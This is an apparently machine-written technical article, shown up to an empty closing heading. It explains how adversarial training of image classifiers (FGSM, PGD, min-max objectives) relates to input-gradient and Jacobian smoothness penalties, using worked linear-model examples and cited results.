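# How adversarial training relates to gradient and Jacobian smoothness penalties in neural networks

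## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and the meanings of "smooth"

Adversarial training trains a neural network to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. At every training step, an algorithm searches for the small change that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered input. Gradient and Jacobian penalties have the same goal, but they leave the inputs unchanged and add a term to the training objective that penalizes large derivatives with respect to the input, so that small input changes have little effect on the output. The two methods are nearly equivalent when the changes are small enough. How close they are depends on the penalty, how the size of a change is measured, and the shape of the network's loss around each input.

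### Classifiers and adversarial examples

Most of this work concerns image classifiers. A classifier takes an input x, which is a long list of pixel values, and computes one number zₖ for each class k. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the correct class is y, the cross-entropy loss is L = −log p(y). With three classes and logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The clean loss is the average loss over unaltered training inputs. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower it.

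Low loss on clean inputs guarantees very little about the loss on nearby inputs. Mądry and Kolter's *Adversarial Robustness* tutorial slides give a standard example. A network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence, but labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence after someone adds a faint pattern, scaled by 0.005. The pattern is not random, though it looks like static. The altered input x + δ is called an adversarial example, and δ is the perturbation.

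The size of a perturbation δ is usually measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, ℓ2 is Euclidean length, and ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes. Given a norm and a radius ε, the perturbation ball is the set of all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) uses 4/255, or four brightness steps on an ordinary 8-bit image, for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The ball only crudely approximates the set of changes that leave an image looking the same to a person. For instance, it leaves out slight rotations, which can also fool a classifier.

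### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a problem with two layers:

minimise over θ: E [ max { L(θ, x + δ, y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε } ]

Here E is the average over pairs of input and label. The inner maximum is the adversarial loss, the largest loss that any perturbation in the ball can produce. The outer problem is ordinary training with the adversarial loss in place of the clean one. This formulation is appealing because it does not depend on a particular attack. If the adversarial loss at an input is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps more than half the probability everywhere in the ball, so no perturbation of the allowed size can change the predicted class.

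Adversarial training needs the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights, but this loss contains a maximum over perturbations δ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, lets us compute the gradient by finding the maximising δ, holding it fixed, and taking the ordinary weight gradient at x + δ. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), turns this into a loop of drawing a batch, finding the worst perturbation of each input, and updating the weights on the perturbed batch. The theorem does not strictly apply, because common networks are not differentiable everywhere and the search for δ only gets near a maximiser. The method still worked in the 2017 experiments, at least in that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

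### Input derivatives and dual norms

The search for δ uses derivatives with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. The input gradient g is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every input coordinate, so each row is the gradient of one logit. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and measures curvature, or how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. On CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and ten classes, the input gradient has 3,072 entries, the Jacobian has 30,720 and the Hessian has more than nine million.

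Close to x, a perturbation δ changes the loss by roughly g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The worst small perturbation is therefore the one in the ball that maximizes g·δ. For a ball of radius one, this maximum is the dual norm of g, and for radius ε it is ε times as large. The dual of ℓp is ℓq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, which pairs ℓ∞ with ℓ1 and ℓ2 with itself.

Two coordinates are enough to see why. Take g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1:

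| Perturbation norm | Shape of the ball | Best perturbation | Rise in loss, to first order | Dual norm of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | square | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ2 | disc | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ1 | diamond | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | ℓ∞: 4 |

In two dimensions, perturbations with equal g·δ lie on lines perpendicular to g. As such a line moves outward in the direction of g, the last point of the ball it touches is the best perturbation. On a disc, that point lies in the direction of g. On a square, it is a corner determined only by the signs of g's components. On a diamond, it is the tip on the axis where g's component is largest in magnitude. For the norms in between, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, derive the general rule that coordinate i of the best perturbation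 is proportional to sign(gᵢ)·|gᵢ|^(q−1). This gives the signs of the gradient when q = 1 and the gradient itself when q = 2.

### One step and many: FGSM and PGD

The corner of the square is the whole of the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Run the image through the network, compute the loss for the true label, and backpropagate to the pixels instead of stopping at the weights. Keep only the sign of each derivative, and move every pixel by ε in that direction:

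δ = ε · sign(g)

FGSM is exact for logistic regression because the loss rises monotonically with a single linear score. When such a model classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this increase to the input's high dimension. If the input has n coordinates and the weights have average magnitude m, the score changes by ε·m·n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

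Random noise of similar size is a poor substitute for adversarial perturbations in training, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. After ordinary training on MNIST, a maxout network (one built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error rate was 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two variants of random noise, and 17.9% after training with FGSM examples.

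One step is only as good as the straight-line approximation behind it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks at the slope afresh each time. For an ℓ∞ ball it runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip any coordinate that has left the interval from x − ε to x + ε back to the nearer end, and return to step 2.

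Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST, with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and ε = 8, both measured in brightness levels. In each case, the steps are enough to reach the edge of the ball from its centre. The name "projected gradient descent" is a misnomer, as Cevher (2024) notes in *Mathematics of Data*, because the procedure increases the loss.

PGD may not find the perturbation δ that maximizes the loss. The loss of a deep network is not concave in δ, so it can have many peaks, and PGD follows the local slope to one that may not be the highest. The loss it finds is therefore a lower bound on the adversarial loss. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes two alternatives. Exact combinatorial search solves the inner maximization problem exactly, and convex relaxation gives a provable upper bound on the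 adversarial loss.

To test how loose the lower bound is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The loss peaks it found were far apart, but their heights clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-following attacks will not find anything much worse, though they could all miss an isolated higher peak. Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the attack. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, all for the same CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues. A weak attack can also fail because of gradient masking, where harmful perturbations exist but the gradients are a poor guide to them.

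The choice of attack also matters during training. Networks trained on FGSM examples at a large radius showed no robustness to PGD. At a small radius, the loss was often close enough to linear that FGSM produced nearly the same examples as PGD, and in those cases training on FGSM examples was reasonable.

### Four senses of "smooth"

People who write about robustness use "smooth" for at least four properties, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

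In the first sense, a smooth function has small first derivatives. A gradient penalty encourages this property but measures the slope only at the training inputs.

The second sense covers the neighbourhood of x as well as x itself. The local Lipschitz constant of the loss on a ball around x is the smallest number C such that |L(u) − L(v)| ≤ C·‖u − v‖ for any two points u and v in the ball. If the loss is differentiable, C is the largest dual norm of the input gradient anywhere in the ball. This sense is the closest to robustness, since the adversarial loss can exceed the loss at x by at most ε·C. Helland and VanHoudnos describe a gradient penalty as smoothing in both senses at once, which is fair for a small enough ball. In a larger ball, the gradient can be small at x but large a short distance away.

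In the third sense, a function is smooth if its second derivatives are small, meaning that it bends little. *Curvature-driven Smoothing in Back-propagation Neural Networks* (1992) proposed a modified error measure based on this sense to reduce over-fitting, long before the first adversarial attacks on image classifiers.

Small slopes do not imply small curvature, or vice versa, as functions of one variable show. The function f(t) = 10⁻⁶·sin(10⁴·t) has a slope that never exceeds 0.01, but its second derivative reaches 100. It oscillates rapidly, but its amplitude is so small that the oscillation is harmless. The straight line f(t) = 100t has no curvature, yet a step of 0.1 changes it by 10. Low curvature makes a function predictable from its slope without making it stable. The function f(t) = 50t² illustrates a problem for gradient penalties. Its slope at t = 0 is zero, so a penalty applied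 there would also be zero. However, a step of 0.1 raises the function by 0.5, and the local Lipschitz constant for that radius is 10.

The fourth sense of "smooth" describes the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. The most familiar one, ReLU, is max(0, t), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at t = 0. GeLU and SiLU have a similar shape but round off the corner, so they count as smooth. Smoothness in this sense means that derivatives exist and vary continuously. It doesn't limit their size, so a SiLU network with large weights can be both steep and sharply curved. A network can also be smooth in one sense but not in another. If ReLU is its only nonlinearity, its logits are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and their slope changes only in abrupt jumps at kinks.

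ReLU's kinks matter in practice because training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with such a penalty. Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed battery of attacks, from 6.82% to 30.00%. With adversarial training, the same replacement raised it by about one percentage point.

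### Two lines of work

Gradient penalties and adversarial training developed separately. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) wanted a network to do better on characters outside its training set, and reasoned that a small change in the input should not change the output. They added a derivative term to the training objective and called the algorithm double backpropagation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) explains that it takes two passes of automatic differentiation, one to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and another through that result to compute the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. Drucker and Le Cun's follow-up, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992), reported significant gains across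 several architectures and test sets. Neither of their papers considered an attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014, training on an equal mix of the clean loss and the loss at FGSM examples. They too reported a gain in generalisation, with test error on unaltered MNIST digits falling from 0.94% to 0.84%. Mądry and colleagues then dropped the clean loss and replaced the single FGSM step with PGD. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) formally connected the two methods. They showed that, for a small radius, training on an equal mix of clean and ℓ2-attacked inputs amounts to double backpropagation, and the FGSM version amounts to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient.

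## Splitting the adversarial loss into a clean loss and a gradient penalty

The formal link between adversarial training and gradient penalties depends on a single approximation, that the loss is nearly linear in small perturbations of a training input. Linear models are useful for testing this approximation because their worst perturbation has an exact formula to compare with.

### Squared loss

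Take a linear regression that predicts a number y as w·x, and write r = y − w·x for the residual. A perturbation δ turns the residual into r − w·δ. As δ ranges over a ball of radius ε, w·δ takes every value from −ε‖w‖\* to ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The squared residual is largest at whichever end pushes it further from zero, so

max (r − w·δ)² = (|r| + ε‖w‖\*)² = r² + 2ε|r|·‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*²

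The first term on the right is the clean loss. The gradient of r² with respect to x is −2r·w, which has dual norm 2|r|·‖w‖\*, so the middle term is exactly ε times the dual norm of the input gradient. A first-order approximation keeps these two terms and drops the last. Here are the values for w = (3, −4), a residual of 1 and ε = 0.1:

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of w | Adversarial loss | First-order value | Dropped term |
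|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1.7² = 2.89 | 1 + 1.4 = 2.4 | 0.49 |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.5² = 2.25 | 1 + 1.0 = 2.0 | 0.25 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 1.4² = 1.96 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0.16 |

Under ℓ∞, the approximation accounts for 74% of the rise in the loss. At a tenth of the radius, it accounts for 97%, because the dropped term shrinks with the square of ε.

The middle term is a product of the residual and the norm of the weights. Ordinary regularised regression minimises a measure of fit plus a penalty that depends only on the weights, and Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, point out that adversarial training does not decompose this way. The product survives averaging over the data. If R is half the mean squared error and the inputs are Gaussian, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the ℓ2 adversarial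 risk as

R + ε·√(2/π)·‖w‖₂·√(2R) + ε²‖w‖₂²/2

The same weights therefore cost more in a model that fits badly than in one that fits well.

### Robust regression and the lasso

Statisticians studied min-max regression before adversarial attacks on image classifiers appeared. Robust regression fits the weights to the worst case of an unknown but bounded error in the input matrix, which has one row per example and one column per feature. Bounding the error in each row separately gives adversarial training, where each example is perturbed within its own limit. Xu and colleagues instead bounded the error in each column, so that a single limit covers a feature's errors across all the examples. They proved in 2008 that this version is equivalent to the square-root lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, λ‖w‖₁, to the root of the mean squared error. The theorem now appears in textbooks such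 as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). The ordinary lasso, which drives many weights to exactly zero, adds the penalty to the mean squared error itself.

Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, placed both methods in one family. Their adversary can move all the training inputs, subject to a limit on the average distance moved. The order p of that average, which runs from 2 to infinity, sets how heavily large moves count. They proved that the worst case is always an adversarial regression in which the adversary divides a total budget among the examples. At p = ∞ every example gets the same budget, which is adversarial training. At p = 2 the worst case is (root mean squared residual + ε‖w‖\*)², which is the single-example formula with the residual replaced by its root mean square over the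 dataset.

On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso gave almost the same coefficients as the strength of regularisation varied. The ℓ2 version behaved much like ridge regression, which penalises ‖w‖₂². The product term explains these similarities. Suppose all targets are positive, each feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. Then every |r| equals r, and the average residual equals the average target, which does not depend on w. The product term is therefore a constant times ‖w‖\*, an ordinary penalty. Under these conditions the ℓ∞ solution is also a lasso solution for some λ, although no formula gives λ in terms of ε. For inputs distributed symmetrically around zero, a similar equivalence holds approximately without the other conditions.

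When a linear model has more weights than examples, adversarial training fits the training data exactly at every radius up to a threshold, and gives the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. Ridge regression and the lasso fit the data exactly only in the limit as λ goes to zero. Suppose there is one training example, with an input x of length 1 and target y = 1, and let w = a·x, with ℓ2 perturbations of radius ε. The adversarial loss is the square of |1 − a| + ε|a|. Between a = 0 and a = 1, the expression inside the square is linear in a with slope ε − 1, so the best a is 1 for any radius below 1 and jumps to 0 for any radius above it. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows.

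At an exact fit, the residual is zero, so the input gradient and the gradient penalty are also zero. The whole adversarial loss, ε²‖w‖\*², is then in the term that the first-order approximation drops.

The product term also lets a user choose the radius without knowing the noise level. The lasso's standard guarantee on prediction error requires λ to grow in proportion to the noise in the outputs, which is usually unknown. In adversarial training, noisier outputs produce larger residuals, which strengthen the penalty even if the radius stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that for ℓ∞ perturbations, a radius proportional to √(log d / n), with d features and n examples, gives a comparable guarantee at any noise level. Stefansson and colleagues extended this independence from noise to the whole family they study.

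*Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) tested such a default radius on the genomes of 504 lines of wheat. The model explained 35% of the variance in a trait, against 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, and the interquartile ranges of the two overlapped almost entirely. The formula also applies to some nonlinear models. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) studied kernel methods, which are linear in a fixed, possibly infinite set of features computed from the input. If the adversary perturbs the features directly, the worst squared loss is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the norm of f defined by the kernel. This is also an upper bound on the loss under a matching set of input perturbations.

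### Logistic loss

For a linear classifier with labels y of −1 or +1, the margin is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). It falls as the margin grows, so the worst perturbation lowers the margin as far as it can, by ε‖w‖\*:

adversarial loss = log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖\* − m))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for ℓ∞ perturbations in 2014. The penalty sits inside the loss, so its effect depends on the margin. With the same weights and radius as before, ε‖w‖\* is 0.7 under ℓ∞:

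| Margin | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Rise | First-order rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.703 | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.103 | 0.410 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.241 | 0.114 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

Weight decay, here a penalty of ε‖w‖₁, would add 0.7 to the loss in every row. Adversarial training adds almost 0.7 for an example the model gets badly wrong, and about 1% of 0.7 for an example with a margin of 5.

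Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that ℓ1 weight decay is more pessimistic than adversarial training, and that the gap widens with several classes. Weight decay then penalises each class's weights as if an attacker could perturb the input separately for each class, when the attacker must use one perturbation for all of them. The paper's MNIST experiments fit this account. Maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on the training set. Smaller coefficients allowed training but did not improve generalisation.

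The penalty does not always fade. Dividing the margin by ‖w‖\* gives the distance from x to the decision boundary, measured in the perturbation norm. Scaling up all the weights drives a correctly classified example's adversarial loss towards zero if the example lies further than ε from the boundary, but makes the loss grow without limit if it lies closer. The penalty therefore persists throughout training if the model cannot keep most of its examples ε away from the boundary, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training makes underfitting worse in such cases.

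### The general case

A deep network has no closed form for the inner maximum, but a Taylor expansion gives an approximate one. Write g for the input gradient at x. Then

L(x + δ) = L(x) + g·δ + ρ(δ)

where ρ(δ) is whatever the linear part misses. The largest value of g·δ over the ball is ε‖g‖\*, by the definition of the dual norm. Let γ, the linearity gap, be the largest absolute value of ρ(δ) in the ball. Adding ρ to the linear part cannot move the maximum by more than γ, so

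adversarial loss = L(x) + ε‖g‖\* + an error between −γ and γ

Halving the radius halves the penalty. If the loss has bounded second derivatives, halving the radius also quarters the usual bound on γ, so the penalty dominates γ at a small enough radius wherever g is not zero. That radius can be very small. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), a training scheme built on a linearised network matched 40-step PGD training on MNIST only for perturbations up to 1.2% of the input's ℓ2 norm.

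Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, were early to write down this penalty for a general ℓp norm. FGSM is the ℓ∞ member of their family, but they preferred the ℓ2 member because it treats all directions of the gradient alike. They also thought that the problem could not be solved exactly even for linear regression. It is hard with several outputs, because it requires maximising a convex function of the perturbation, but the formula above solves it exactly when there is a single output.

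In the tables for squared and logistic loss, the first-order value is below the adversarial loss in every row. It can never exceed the adversarial loss when the loss is convex in the input, meaning that its graph never lies below any of its tangents. The first-order value is the highest value of the tangent within the ball. Where the tangent reaches this value, the loss is at least as high, and the adversarial loss is the maximum loss within the ball, so it is at least as high too.

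Network losses are not convex in the input, but part of the argument still holds for networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Their logits are piecewise linear in the input, and cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the first-order value is again an underestimate if the best first-order step stays inside the linear region that contains x. If the step leaves that region, the first-order value can be too high or too low. For example, if a unit that was raising the loss switches off halfway along the step, the loss stops rising while the linear approximation keeps increasing.

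For a guarantee at any radius, the gradient at x is not enough. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proved a bound for two-class classifiers with logistic loss, where f is the score whose sign decides the class:

average rise in loss ≤ ε · average of the largest ‖∇f(x + δ)‖\* in the ball

The logistic loss never changes faster than the score, and the score can change by at most ε times its steepest slope in the ball, so the loss can rise by at most that amount. This bound has no remainder term, but it requires the slope at every point of the ball, and it doesn't account for the penalty shrinking at large margins. For a linear classifier the bound is ε‖w‖\*, or 0.7 in the example above, which is about a hundred times the true rise at a margin of 5. Suggala and colleagues also proved a lower bound for linear classifiers, half of ε‖w‖\* times the error rate.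 It holds because the penalty on a misclassified example is always at least half of ε‖w‖\*.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied what happens to the penalty as the radius goes to zero. They analysed ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with a close variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the clean loss plus the largest harmful change in the network's output within the ball. When the clean loss is the absolute error and outputs lie between 0 and 1, this is exactly adversarial training. They let the dataset and the network grow while the radius and the weight decay shrink at suitable rates. In the limit, the gradient penalty only breaks ties between classifiers with the lowest possible clean loss. Among these, training selects one that minimises the average dual norm of the output's gradient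 plus a multiple of a measure of complexity. For a linear model under ℓ∞ perturbations, this sum is ‖w‖₁ plus a multiple of ‖w‖₂, which again favours sparse weights.

### Mixing clean and attacked examples

Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, changes the weight of the penalty. To first order,

½·L(x) + ½·(L(x) + ε‖g‖\*) = L(x) + (ε/2)·‖g‖\*

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show in Proposition 3 that training on an equal mix of clean and attacked examples at radius ε matches a gradient penalty of weight ε/2, or equivalently training on attacked examples alone at radius ε/2. A fair comparison between a gradient penalty and adversarial training has to allow for this factor of two, and they used the matched weight in their experiments testing the correspondence.

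Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, reached the same correspondence from the direction of the weight updates. They wanted to train with a penalty λ·P(g), where P is some measure of the size of the input gradient. Its derivative with respect to the weights involves mixed second derivatives of the loss, which are expensive to compute in full. Their method, DataGrad, estimates the derivative from two ordinary passes of backpropagation:

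1. Compute the input gradient g at x.
2. Compute v, the gradient of P at g. If P is the ℓ1 norm, v is sign(g).
3. Form a second input, x + φv, with φ a small constant.
4. Compute the weight gradient of the loss at both inputs, and divide the difference by φ.

With the ℓ1 norm, the second input is an FGSM example of radius φ. Adding the estimate to the ordinary weight gradient gives an update in the direction

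(1 − λ/φ)·∇L(x) + (λ/φ)·∇L(x + φv)

where ∇ now means the gradient with respect to the weights. Setting λ = φ removes the clean example and leaves pure FGSM training. Setting λ = φ/2 gives Goodfellow's equal mix, with the same factor of one half as before.

Ororbia and colleagues concluded that several earlier forms of adversarial training optimise a gradient penalty. This is true only to the extent that the difference in step 4 approximates a derivative. Goodfellow's ε of 0.25 on MNIST moves every pixel with a nonzero derivative by a quarter of its range. Over a step that large, the difference between two weight gradients can be a poor approximation of the derivative at the starting point.

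### Orienting and smoothing

Helland and VanHoudnos interpret the two terms of the first-order split geometrically. In their reading, the clean loss orients the decision boundary, because it is low when the boundary separates the classes, but it does not distinguish among the many boundaries that do so. The gradient penalty smooths the classifier around the training data. They argue that the combination makes the adversarial perturbations of robust networks look like recognisable objects to people.

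As a description of what adversarial training adds, this is useful. It does suggest that the terms do separate jobs, though, and for cross-entropy they do not. The loss is −log p(y), so its input gradient is −∇p(y)/p(y), and

ε‖g‖\* = ε·‖∇p(y)‖\* / p(y)

Helland and VanHoudnos include this factor of 1/p(y) in their derivation and interpret it as discouraging scores that are too large as well as too small. For the correct label, it discourages only scores that are too small, because the factor is smallest when p(y) = 1. The same slope in the probability is penalized nine times as heavily at p(y) = 0.1 as at p(y) = 0.9.

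The dependence is clearer in terms of logits. With two classes, let m be the correct class's logit minus the other's. The slope of p(y) is p(y)·(1 − p(y)) times the slope of m, so the penalty simplifies to

ε·(1 − p(y))·‖∇m‖\*

The smoothing term is the slope of the logit margin multiplied by the probability of the wrong class, which the clean loss pushes down. Lyu and colleagues saw this as an advantage because the penalty adapts to each example and does not over-regularise where the model already does well.

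The drawback is that a network can shrink the penalty without becoming any smoother. Take the linear classifier with w = (3, −4) again, an example with margin 2, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. The attack lowers the margin by 2.8, so it succeeds. Now multiply the weights and the bias by five. The decision boundary does not move and the same attacks succeed, but the probability of the wrong class collapses:

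| | Original weights | Weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean loss | 0.127 | 0.00005 |
| Gradient penalty, ε‖g‖\* | 0.334 | 0.0006 |
| First-order value | 0.461 | 0.0007 |
| Adversarial loss | 1.171 | 4.018 |

The clean loss and the gradient penalty both fall by a factor of several hundred or more, while the adversarial loss more than triples. At this one example, training with a gradient penalty would therefore push the network toward the change, while adversarial training would push it away.

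### Random noise instead of an adversary

A network can also train on inputs with random noise added, and this too amounts to a penalty on derivatives, but a different one. For linear regression the calculation is again exact. Let the noise have independent coordinates with mean zero and variance τ². The average of (r − w·δ)² is then

r² + τ²‖w‖₂²

which is ridge regression. With w = (3, −4), a residual of 1 and noise of +0.1 or −0.1 on each coordinate, the four equally likely outcomes give losses of 0.09, 0.81, 1.21 and 2.89. Their average is 1.25. The last outcome is the one an ℓ∞ adversary would choose, and two of the others lower the loss. Averaging cancels the term proportional to the gradient, which is the leading term for an adversary, and leaves only a squared term.

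For a general loss, the average rise is about τ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its diagonal entries). With squared loss and a model f whose residuals average to zero at each input, this reduces to τ²‖∇f(x)‖₂². Christopher Bishop established the result in 1995. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) restates it as an equivalence, under certain conditions, between input noise and Tikhonov regularisation, the general name for squared penalties of this kind.

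To relate noise to adversarial perturbations, Lyu and colleagues extended their ℓ2 expansion to second order. They replaced the Hessian with the product of the gradient and its transpose, and found that the adversary adds ε‖g‖₂ + (ε²/2)·‖g‖₂² to the loss. The last term has the form of the noise penalty. The replacement is crude. For a linear logistic classifier, the true Hessian is p(y)/(1 − p(y)) times their estimate, so the estimate understates the curvature by a factor of nine at an input classified correctly with 90% confidence.

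The adversary's penalty is also proportional to the perturbation radius, while the noise penalty is proportional to the radius squared, so the ratio between them grows as perturbations shrink. In the regression example, the ℓ∞ adversary raises the loss about 8 times as much as the noise does at a radius of 0.1, and 58 times as much at 0.01. An ℓ∞ adversary shifts a linear score in proportion to the number of inputs, while random signs typically shift it only in proportion to the square root of that number. With 3,072 weights of equal magnitude, one for each input value of a CIFAR-10 image, the adversary's shift is about 55 times as large.

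## How gradient penalties and Jacobian penalties relate

With two classes, the gradient penalty is the slope of the logit margin multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. With more classes there is no single margin, and each row of the Jacobian J is the slope of a different logit. A Jacobian penalty applies to every row, whereas a gradient penalty applies to only one combination of them.

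### The gradient as a combination of rows

In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

L = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (logit of the correct class)

The derivative of the logarithm with respect to zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is p(k). The other term contributes −1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities and e the label vector, with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is then p − e, and the chain rule gives the input gradient:

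g = Jᵀ(p − e)

In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) proved this identity to show that double backpropagation, which penalises the squared ℓ2 norm of g, belongs to the same family as Jacobian penalties.

Take a network with two input coordinates and three classes. At some input, the rows of its Jacobian are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and its probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The gradient depends heavily on which class is correct:

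| | Class 1 correct | Class 2 correct |
|---|---|---|
| p − e | (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.9, −0.95, 0.05) |
| Input gradient g | (−0.2, 0) | (1.8, −1) |
| ℓ2 norm of g | 0.2 | 2.06 |

Both columns use the same network and input, but the double backpropagation penalty is about a hundred times larger when the prediction is wrong. When class 1 is correct, the gradient along the second coordinate is zero because the rows for classes 2 and 3 get equal weights and cancel, even though moving along that coordinate raises one wrong logit and lowers the other.

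### Bounding the gradient by the Jacobian

Two matrix norms measure the size of the whole Jacobian. The spectral norm, S, is the largest ℓ2 change in the logits, to first order, per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. The Frobenius norm, F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example, a unit step along the first coordinate changes the logits by (2, 0, 0), which has length 2, and a unit step along the second changes them by (0, 1, −1), which has length √2. No unit step changes the logits by more than 2, so S = 2. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths, so F = √(4 + 2) ≈ 2.45.

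Since g = Jᵀ(p − e), its ℓ2 norm is at most S times the length of p − e. That length depends on how much probability the network gives to wrong classes:

‖p − e‖₂² = (1 − p(y))² + Σ p(k)² over wrong classes k ≤ 2·(1 − p(y))²

The inequality holds because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p(y), and the squares of non-negative numbers never add up to more than the square of their sum. *What Shared Prefixes Hide* (2026) uses the same step to bound weight gradients in language models. F is never smaller than S, so

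‖g‖₂ ≤ √2·(1 − p(y))·S ≤ √2·S ≤ √2·F

With class 1 correct, the four quantities are 0.2, 0.28, 2.83 and 3.46. With class 2 correct, they are 2.06, 2.69, 2.83 and 3.46. No factor smaller than √2 works for every network. For example, if a network has two classes with Jacobian rows a and −a and is almost certain of the wrong class, the length of g is close to 2‖a‖₂, while S and F both equal √2·‖a‖₂.

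A small Jacobian therefore guarantees a small gradient, but the converse does not hold. As with two classes, the factor 1 − p(y) makes the gradient penalty close to zero wherever the network confidently predicts the correct class. In the example, with class 1 correct, multiplying all the logits by five cuts the gradient norm from 0.2 to about 0.00001 but raises F from 2.45 to 12.25, so a Jacobian penalty discourages such rescaling.

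The spectral norm is the tighter bound, but the Frobenius norm is easier to compute and at most √K times as large with K classes. Varga and colleagues therefore treat the Frobenius norm as a stand-in for the spectral norm. They also warn that penalties within a constant factor of each other can lead to very different models, as ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on weights do.

### Penalising the Frobenius norm

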